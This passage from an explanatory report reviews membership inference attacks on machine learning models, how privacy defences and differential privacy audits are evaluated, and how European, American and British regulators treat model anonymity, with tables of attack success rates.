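so anyone who can measure the distance can work out how the confidence values rank. The team expected roughly the same relationship in neural networks, and the attacks bore this out. On images, about 2,500 queries per record were enough to match an attack that saw the confidence values, at a cost of roughly $0.25.

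The table shows the percentage of membership guesses that were correct on four of the 2017 datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so the label-only results are the same with or without it.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
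| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

Shokri and colleagues had found that returning only a label reduced their attack on purchase data to about the level of the gap attack. That protection depended on the attacker making only one query, whereas the attack in the table used 10,000.

The 50.0% column should have raised suspicion. Anyone who receives confidence values also receives the label, so they can always run the gap attack. If a confidence attack does worse than the gap attack, the tester has used the wrong attack. The original MemGuard tests used attacks tuned on models without MemGuard, so those attacks relied on high confidence that the defence had removed. Hu and colleagues' survey reports that Song and Mittal also broke MemGuard, using simple measures computed from the model's outputs.

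Adversarial regularisation did a little better. It brought a confidence attack to within three percentage points of chance. Label-only attacks still worked because the defence barely reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, but they were at most three points better than the gap attack.

Even data augmentation, a common remedy for overfitting, could make a network more vulnerable to membership inference. On a network trained with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, adding shifted copies of each image raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence attack. But an attack that queried the network with shifted copies became more accurate, because the network had learned to recognise the copies too. This attack eventually became more accurate than the confidence attack had been on the network trained without them.

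Only strong weight decay and differentially private training consistently reduced leakage, including for outliers, and both lowered test accuracy. Private training that matched the accuracy of undefended networks had an ε above 100. However, these networks were badly overfitted. The gap attack was 83.5% accurate on the CIFAR-100 network, which implies a gap of 67 points between training and test accuracy. The experiments show that masking confidence does not remove a leak, but they give little evidence of how large the leak is in a well-trained model.

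### Testing the most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argued in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that most tests of defences were still flawed because they averaged results over whole datasets, used attacks that were not adapted to the defence, and compared the defence with poorly tuned private training.

Averages can hide a few badly exposed records, as the clinical study by Knolle's team also showed. Aerni's team used 20,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the likelihood-ratio attack's success on each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, compared with about 4% for the average image.

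Training 20,000 networks for every defence is impractical, so the team planted 500 canaries chosen to resemble the most exposed record. It trained 64 networks per defence, each with a random half of the canaries. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels worked well as canaries. Using the 500 most exposed real images would have given an average of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

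The canaries and the attack had to suit each defence:

- **HAMP** trains the network to be less confident, then replaces its confidence values with random ones in the same order. The team used a label-only attack.
- **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling below a threshold. Wrongly labelled canaries were enough.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on each image using only predictions from models that never saw it. Its designers had proved that the first stage leaks nothing about an image when queried on that image alone. But a wrong label can leak through predictions on a near-copy. Adding near-copies raised detection of wrongly labelled canaries from 13.8% to 52.7%.
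- **Data-free distillation** trains the released model only on synthetic images, labelled by a model that saw the real ones. Wrong labels leaked through anyway.
- **Self-supervised learning** trains most of the network without labels, so wrong labels made poor canaries. The team used images from ImageNet, and attacked the network's internal features directly.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Members found, ordinary records | Members found, canaries |
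|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
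| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

All rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The column for ordinary records uses the standard likelihood-ratio attack, as a conventional evaluation would. For the defences without a guarantee, leakage was 7 to 56 times as high under the stricter test on canaries. Distillation ranked safest of these defences on ordinary records but second worst on canaries.

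The DP-SGD networks had an ε above 3,000 at medium accuracy and above 100 million at high accuracy, which is too large to formally rule out any realistic attack. Even so, the medium-accuracy version leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the other defences, and was slightly more accurate. In the canary experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, clipping and a little noise similarly hid a planted number even at an ε of a billion.

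DP-SGD lost this advantage when it was tuned for still higher accuracy. At 91.8% accuracy, it leaked more than SELENA, which was also more accurate. These results come from one dataset, and the low leakage figures for DP-SGD measure only how well the tested attacks worked. Still, anyone who gives up a formal guarantee for accuracy now has to explain why their method is better than DP-SGD with less noise.

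Newer defences are not always tested this way. In April 2026 Xingli Fang and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University presented a method that modifies a network's weights and then fine-tunes it. They had found that a few weights account for a significant part of the privacy risk and are also among the most important for accuracy. According to AlphaGalileo's *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, their method balanced privacy and performance better than four others against two recent attacks. The announcement mentions no test aimed at the most exposed records, and an average result cannot show how well the method protects them.

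### From an attack to an epsilon

For private training, an attack can do more than rank defences. It can put a number on ε. Rearranging the differential privacy limit, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

If an attack detects a record 5% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio of the two rates is 50. The training procedure's true ε is then at least ln 50, or about 3.9, and a δ of 0.00001 does not visibly change this figure. A developer's claim that ε is 1 would therefore be false.

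The rates here describe repeated training runs with and without one chosen record, and an auditor can only estimate them. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack gives 50 true positives and one false positive. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 3.7% and the false-positive rate at most 0.56%, so the audit establishes only that ε is at least about 1.9. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same observed rates, this lower bound would rise to about 3.7. Auditors usually allow for sampling error with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating proportions.

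*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used this approach to test whether DP-SGD is more private than its proof suggests. Ordinary membership attacks measured very little privacy loss, so the researchers planted records designed to be detectable. Clipping weakens records that rely on large gradients, so theirs instead shifted the model's parameters in the direction in which they normally vary least, where a small shift is easier to detect. The privacy loss they measured was about ten times as high as earlier methods had found, and within about a factor of ten of the proven bound. Better proofs had already lowered that bound more than a thousandfold compared with naive accounting, and the audit showed that no further improvement of that size was possible.

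*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) closed the remaining gap between measured and proven ε by testing increasingly powerful attackers. The weakest could query the finished model about a randomly chosen record. Stronger ones could craft the record, see every intermediate model, or insert a gradient of their choice. The strongest also chose the whole training set, and the ε measured from its attack matched the proven bound. The bound can therefore hardly be tightened without assuming a weaker attacker.

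*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) obtained nearly tight results on ordinary datasets rather than a pathological one, and with two training runs instead of thousands. The method requires the auditor to see every update. Because the noise in DP-SGD follows a known normal distribution, the auditor can estimate its effect from common outcomes and calculate the probability of rare ones without observing them.

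### Auditing in one training run

Even two runs are too many if a single run costs millions of dollars. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries:

1. Prepare *m* canaries and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "included" for the canaries that look most like members and "excluded" for those that look least like them, and make no guess about the rest.
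5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is 0, each guess about a coin has a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of being right. Steinke and colleagues proved that, for this purpose, an auditor can count the correct guesses as if each guess came from a separate training run. If an auditor gets 170 of 200 guesses right, then with 95% confidence the underlying success rate is at least 80%, and ε is at least ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4.

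With access to every update, Steinke and colleagues measured a lower bound of 1.8 on ε for a CIFAR-10 network with a proven upper bound of 4. The canaries lowered its accuracy by less than 5%. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) describes such audits as valid but apparently not tight, so even unlimited canaries might leave the measured value below the true one. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this gap to reducing each canary to a yes-or-no guess. They instead add up the canaries' raw signals, whose total approximately follows a normal distribution, and get stronger lower bounds from the same single run.

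### An audit that exposed a false claim

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) reported a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer of the network instead of each example's final gradient. One configuration classified 98.9% of MNIST test digits correctly with a claimed ε of 0.21, a guarantee about 30 times as strong as that of the best earlier method.

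In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues ran the published code. They gave one test digit a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their attack checked only whether the loss on that digit was below 2.64.

| | Count | Rate | Limit after allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 4,922 | 4.922% | At least 4.491% |
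| False positives | 174 | 0.174% | At most 0.274% |

The two limits give an ε of at least ln(0.0449/0.00274), or 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21. If the claim had been true, an attack with this false-positive rate could have detected the digit about 0.2% of the time, not 4.9%. The chance of a sampling error this large was below one in ten billion.

The error was in the code, not in the mathematics of the method. The code divided the noise by the batch size, 4,096, because its author assumed that each example's gradient was clipped before averaging. Clipping actually happened after averaging, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. They also noted that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours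 on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

A later one-run audit in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected a bug of the same kind at every privacy setting tested, whereas an earlier method had detected it only when the claimed ε was small. Loose audits can miss bugs at larger values because a broken program with a claimed ε of 8 passes if the audit can measure an ε of only 3.

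### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that ε is at least a certain size, but a failed one puts no upper limit on it. Jagielski and colleagues trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with clipping but no noise, so no finite ε applied and the training had no privacy guarantee. A standard planted-record attack gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11. An auditor who relied on that result would have judged the training extremely private.

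In 2021, Nasr and colleagues ran their weakest attack on CIFAR-10 networks with a proven ε of 4 and measured an ε of 0.31. They suggested that the proof might be too pessimistic or the attack too weak. Such a difference can have several causes, only some of which would protect the people whose data was used in training.

Sampling error explains much of the gap in this case. The attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a ratio that would give an ε of 2.1 if the rates were exact. Allowing for sampling error over 1,000 trials reduced this to 0.31. With the same allowance, even an attack that was right in all 1,000 trials could establish an ε of only 5.6, and establishing an ε of 8 would take about 11 times as many trials. When the bound is an ε in the thousands, no audit that counts successes could come near it, so the gap between the audit's result and the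 bound is not evidence that the training is more private than the bound implies.

The proof also covers attackers stronger than most real ones, who can see every update and choose the gradients, and it covers the worst possible record in the worst possible dataset. An outsider who queries a finished model about a typical patient has none of these advantages, so the lower leakage in that situation is probably real. Leakage also depends on training settings that ε does not reflect. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites research in which models with the same guarantee leaked very different amounts depending on those settings.

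Developers can enforce some of these restrictions by computing the gradients themselves and releasing only the final model. But keeping the updates secret does not dependably protect privacy. In the 2021 experiments, an attacker with only the final model did almost as well as one with every intermediate model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent audits that came close to the proven bound using only the final model and a planted image.

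### A defence designed around audits

Modi and colleagues propose targeting the measured ε as well as the proven one. Their version of DP-SGD scores examples during training and filters out those that look most like outliers. Ordinary outlier filters can break a privacy proof, because adding one record may change which other records the filter removes. In this method, an example's score depends on other records only through the privately trained model. The team proved that two datasets differing in one record differ in only one after filtering, so the original guarantee still holds.

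Modi and colleagues tested the filter more thoroughly than most designers of defences do, using every type of planted image they knew of, a label-only attack, and canaries built to evade the filter. The measured ε fell in every case, sometimes to nearly zero, with little loss of accuracy. They accept that this may reflect a blind spot in current audits rather than better privacy. They also examined attackers who control gradients, to whom the filter may be more vulnerable.

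The method removes outliers, and canaries are outliers, so a near-zero reading is weaker evidence about the records that remain. The team partly checked this and found no other records with exposure comparable to that of canaries under unfiltered DP-SGD. A hospital would also worry that the filter could remove records of its patients with rare conditions. In the team's tests, filtering did mild harm to minority groups if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

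## What developers, standards bodies and regulators did with the results

Formal privacy guarantees predated the two 2017 papers, so the papers did not create the case for them. Shokri and colleagues cited the 2006 paper that defined differential privacy and the 2016 paper on DP-SGD, and they treated private training as an existing remedy. The 2017 papers could add evidence that ordinary models needed it. Later papers, software and official guidance show how far others used that evidence.

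### What the 2017 papers added

Abadi and colleagues had already cited an attack called model inversion as a reason for DP-SGD. The attacker searches for an image that a face-recognition model confidently assigns to a particular person, and the result can be a recognisable face.

Shokri and colleagues argued that model inversion reveals little about individual training records. Each class in the face-recognition model was one person, so the search produced an average of that person's photographs. When they ran model inversion on a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a class such as "truck" contains many different objects, the images were unrecognisable or at best vaguely like the class average. Another team had used model inversion to infer patients' genetic traits from a drug-dosing model. Its guesses were only about 4% more accurate for people in the training data than for others, so they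 relied mostly on a medical fact about the whole population.

The shadow-model attack used only ordinary queries to isolate the part of the leak that depends on a person's own record. It also gave a numerical measure of that leak, and Shokri and colleagues proposed using the attack to compare models and cloud services and to test future defences. They also pointed out that most research on private machine learning at the time protected the data only during training, for example by computing on encrypted records. These methods produce the same model as ordinary training, so it leaks just as much.

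The random-label paper affected the privacy debate less directly, because it was about generalisation and contained no attack. Privacy researchers such as Yeom and colleagues used its results as evidence that large networks have room to store their training data.

### Reasons given in later work

Later advocates of differential privacy do not always cite the 2017 papers as their main reason, which suggests that those papers may not have been decisive. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) opens with the privacy risks of large language models. It gives the 2021 extraction of training text from a language model as its example of a leak, and cites two papers from 2015 when it introduces membership inference attacks.

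The main American guidance on the subject has origins other than the 2017 findings. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fulfils an assignment from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to its abstract. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still published the final version of the guidelines that March. NIST also gave the practical reason that, without standards, buyers struggle to judge a software vendor's claim that nobody could re-identify a person in its data.

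The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, cites the shadow-model paper in an opinion on AI models as one of eleven works on inferring information from a model. The list also includes the 2021 paper on the likelihood-ratio attack and Jie Zhang's argument that membership attacks cannot prove what a model was trained on.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to parameters, citing a 2019 paper on double descent and a talk on synthetic data. The part of the opinion on anonymity does not cite the random-label paper, although it touches on the same subject.

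These documents support a modest claim about the 2017 papers' influence. The shadow-model attack became part of the standard evidence that models can expose personal data, alongside later and stronger attacks. There is much less evidence that the random-label experiments persuaded anyone outside research to adopt a formal privacy guarantee.

### Tools and products

Companies such as Google and Amazon offered services that chose a model for the customer and hid the details. Shokri and colleagues recommended that these companies consider leakage as well as accuracy when choosing a model, warn customers about the risk, and tell them more about the model and the available protections.

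Some of this advice became software, mostly as optional tools. In 2020 Google added membership inference tests to TensorFlow Privacy, its open-source library for training models with DP-SGD, which provides a formal privacy guarantee. Sasi Kumar Murakonda and Reza Shokri released ML Privacy Meter the same year. They presented it as a way for organisations to measure the risk to training data in the impact assessments that European law requires for some uses of personal data.

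The clearest commercial use of the guarantee is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, whose models learn from what people type to suggest the next word. By 2023 Google had deployed more than twenty of these models with differential privacy, and it said that all future neural language models for the keyboard would require a differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers everything a user contributes, not just each message separately, which avoids the problem that arises when one patient contributes several scans. Gboard is well suited to differential privacy because it has a very large number of users and needs to learn only common phrases.

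As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no differential privacy guarantee for their flagship models. VaultGemma, which has one, is a small research model. The companies also do not appear to report membership tests for their flagship models routinely. A weak result from such a test would not be very informative, because the available attacks work poorly on pre-training data.

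### When a model counts as anonymous

In Europe, the practical importance of a leak depends on the legal definition of personal data, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not anonymous data. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside that definition.

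According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. The EDPB therefore considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to "any data subject" and take into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

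A developer has a strong reason to claim that its models are anonymous. The EDPB considers that if a company trains a model on unlawfully processed data but can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. If the company cannot show that its anonymisation measures were effective, an authority may find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

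The EDPB's opinion is addressed to national authorities and does not oblige developers to use any particular method. It lists things an authority may examine, including the choice of data sources, regularisation and, "crucially", privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy. The list is non-prescriptive, and the EDPB says that no item on it is conclusive. The opinion also sets no value for epsilon. A model could therefore qualify without differential privacy, and might fail to qualify with it if epsilon were very large.

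The EDPB says authorities should also look at how thoroughly a developer tested the model against membership inference, extraction and other attacks, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one available only to employees. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. It weighs the design, the theoretical analysis and the test results together, without ranking a proof above a test.

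### The 2026 draft on anonymisation

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymous data in general. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The text may still change, as the public consultation runs until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

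Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person from the data. Data that fails one of these three criteria needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

The third criterion matters most for trained models, and the draft lists membership inference under it. In the EDPB's example, somebody works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that Alex's data went into it, which reveals that Alex is a member. An inference is meaningful only if it could affect the person's rights and interests and does not just follow from facts about the population. Learning that someone was in a cancer dataset would almost certainly qualify, but learning that they were in a random sample of hospital stays might not.

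The draft proposes a comparison to decide whether an inference comes from a person's own data, and it closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without anything about John Smith, and *A* the anonymisation process. An inference about Smith that works equally well from *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D′*) cannot depend on his data, but if it works only from *A*(*D*), the released data relates to him.

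Differential privacy measures the difference between these two cases, but the draft does not specify how large a difference is acceptable. It mentions only a significantly different belief on which somebody might act. If an attacker starts out 10% sure that Smith was in the data, differential privacy limits how sure the attacker can become to 23% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 8. The 99.7% limit clearly offers no assurance by itself, and a lawyer could argue either way about the 23% limit.

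The comparison also removes everything about Smith, because the EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual. A hospital would therefore need a guarantee for each patient, rather than for each scan, to match the legal test.

The commentator digidata notes in *Anonymisation After SRB* that the EDPB's draft does not tell readers when to use differential privacy, synthetic data or other techniques. The draft does recommend reassessing anonymised data periodically, since data can become personal again as attacks improve. This is an indirect reason to prefer a formal proof, because a correct differential privacy bound would still hold in 2030, when a membership test from 2026 may be out of date.

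Separate proposed changes to the GDPR could make training itself easier to justify. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus package. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's text would let developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this basis, though its use is disputed. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027.

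The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In its original proposal, quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, the European Commission accepts that a model may sometimes retain personal data. Developers would therefore still have to establish whether a finished model is anonymous, even if the package passes.

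### American and British guidance

The NIST guidelines help organisations that are considering differential privacy judge whether a particular guarantee is meaningful. Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. The noise that was 4,096 times too small shows why describing such mistakes is useful. The guidelines are advisory and do not require anyone to adopt differential privacy.

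NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, updated in March 2025. The taxonomy describes differential privacy as a mitigation for membership inference and recommends audits as a complement. Of the public bodies discussed here, NIST emphasises formal privacy proofs the most.

In its guidance on AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office says that organisations supplying trained models to others should assess whether the models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack, and should reduce the risk. It names membership inference as one such attack and overfitting as a possible cause of vulnerability to it. Its separate 2023 guidance presents differential privacy as one technology to consider, and accepts that it can make data anonymous if enough noise is added.

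### Whether the realistic risk justifies the cost

None of these bodies has made differential privacy compulsory, and some researchers would agree with that decision. One argument is that a well-regularised model leaks too little to matter, as the PoPETs study of the likelihood-ratio attack suggested. On this view, differential privacy lowers accuracy and raises computing costs to protect against an attack that would rarely work. The fact that NIH found no victims in genomic data also supports this argument.

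*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* defines a weaker standard than differential privacy, called practical membership privacy, which accounts for attackers' uncertainty about the dataset. Real attackers know much less about it than the worst-case attacker whom differential privacy guards against. The paper finds that a large epsilon often translates into a much smaller value under this standard. This supports using private training even when its formal guarantee is weak, and it fits the experiments in which DP-SGD with an enormous epsilon still hid most canaries. But the protection depends on attackers' knowledge staying limited, which a developer cannot ensure after publishing a model.

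The opposing camp judges risk by the most exposed person, because a low average risk does not protect the highly exposed patients whom Knolle and colleagues found. The EDPB agrees on this point. Under its draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every individual in it, and an attack can succeed by identifying just one. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, because motives are hard to establish and can change.

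The EDPB counts an inference as a violation only if the attacker can tell that it is reliable. In one of its examples, somebody infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, but only one inference is reliable and there is no way to tell which, so the EDPB does not count this as a violation. This is a reason to measure attacks at a very low false-positive rate, as Carlini's team does, rather than by average accuracy.

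European regulators have therefore adopted part of each argument. They consider only the means that an attacker is reasonably likely to use, which is more lenient than differential privacy, and they accept a small remaining risk. But they apply that test to every person in the data. A hospital that keeps a model on its own computers may be able to show that no likely attacker could reach it. If the hospital publishes the model, a low average success rate for membership inference attacks would not be enough to call it anonymous.
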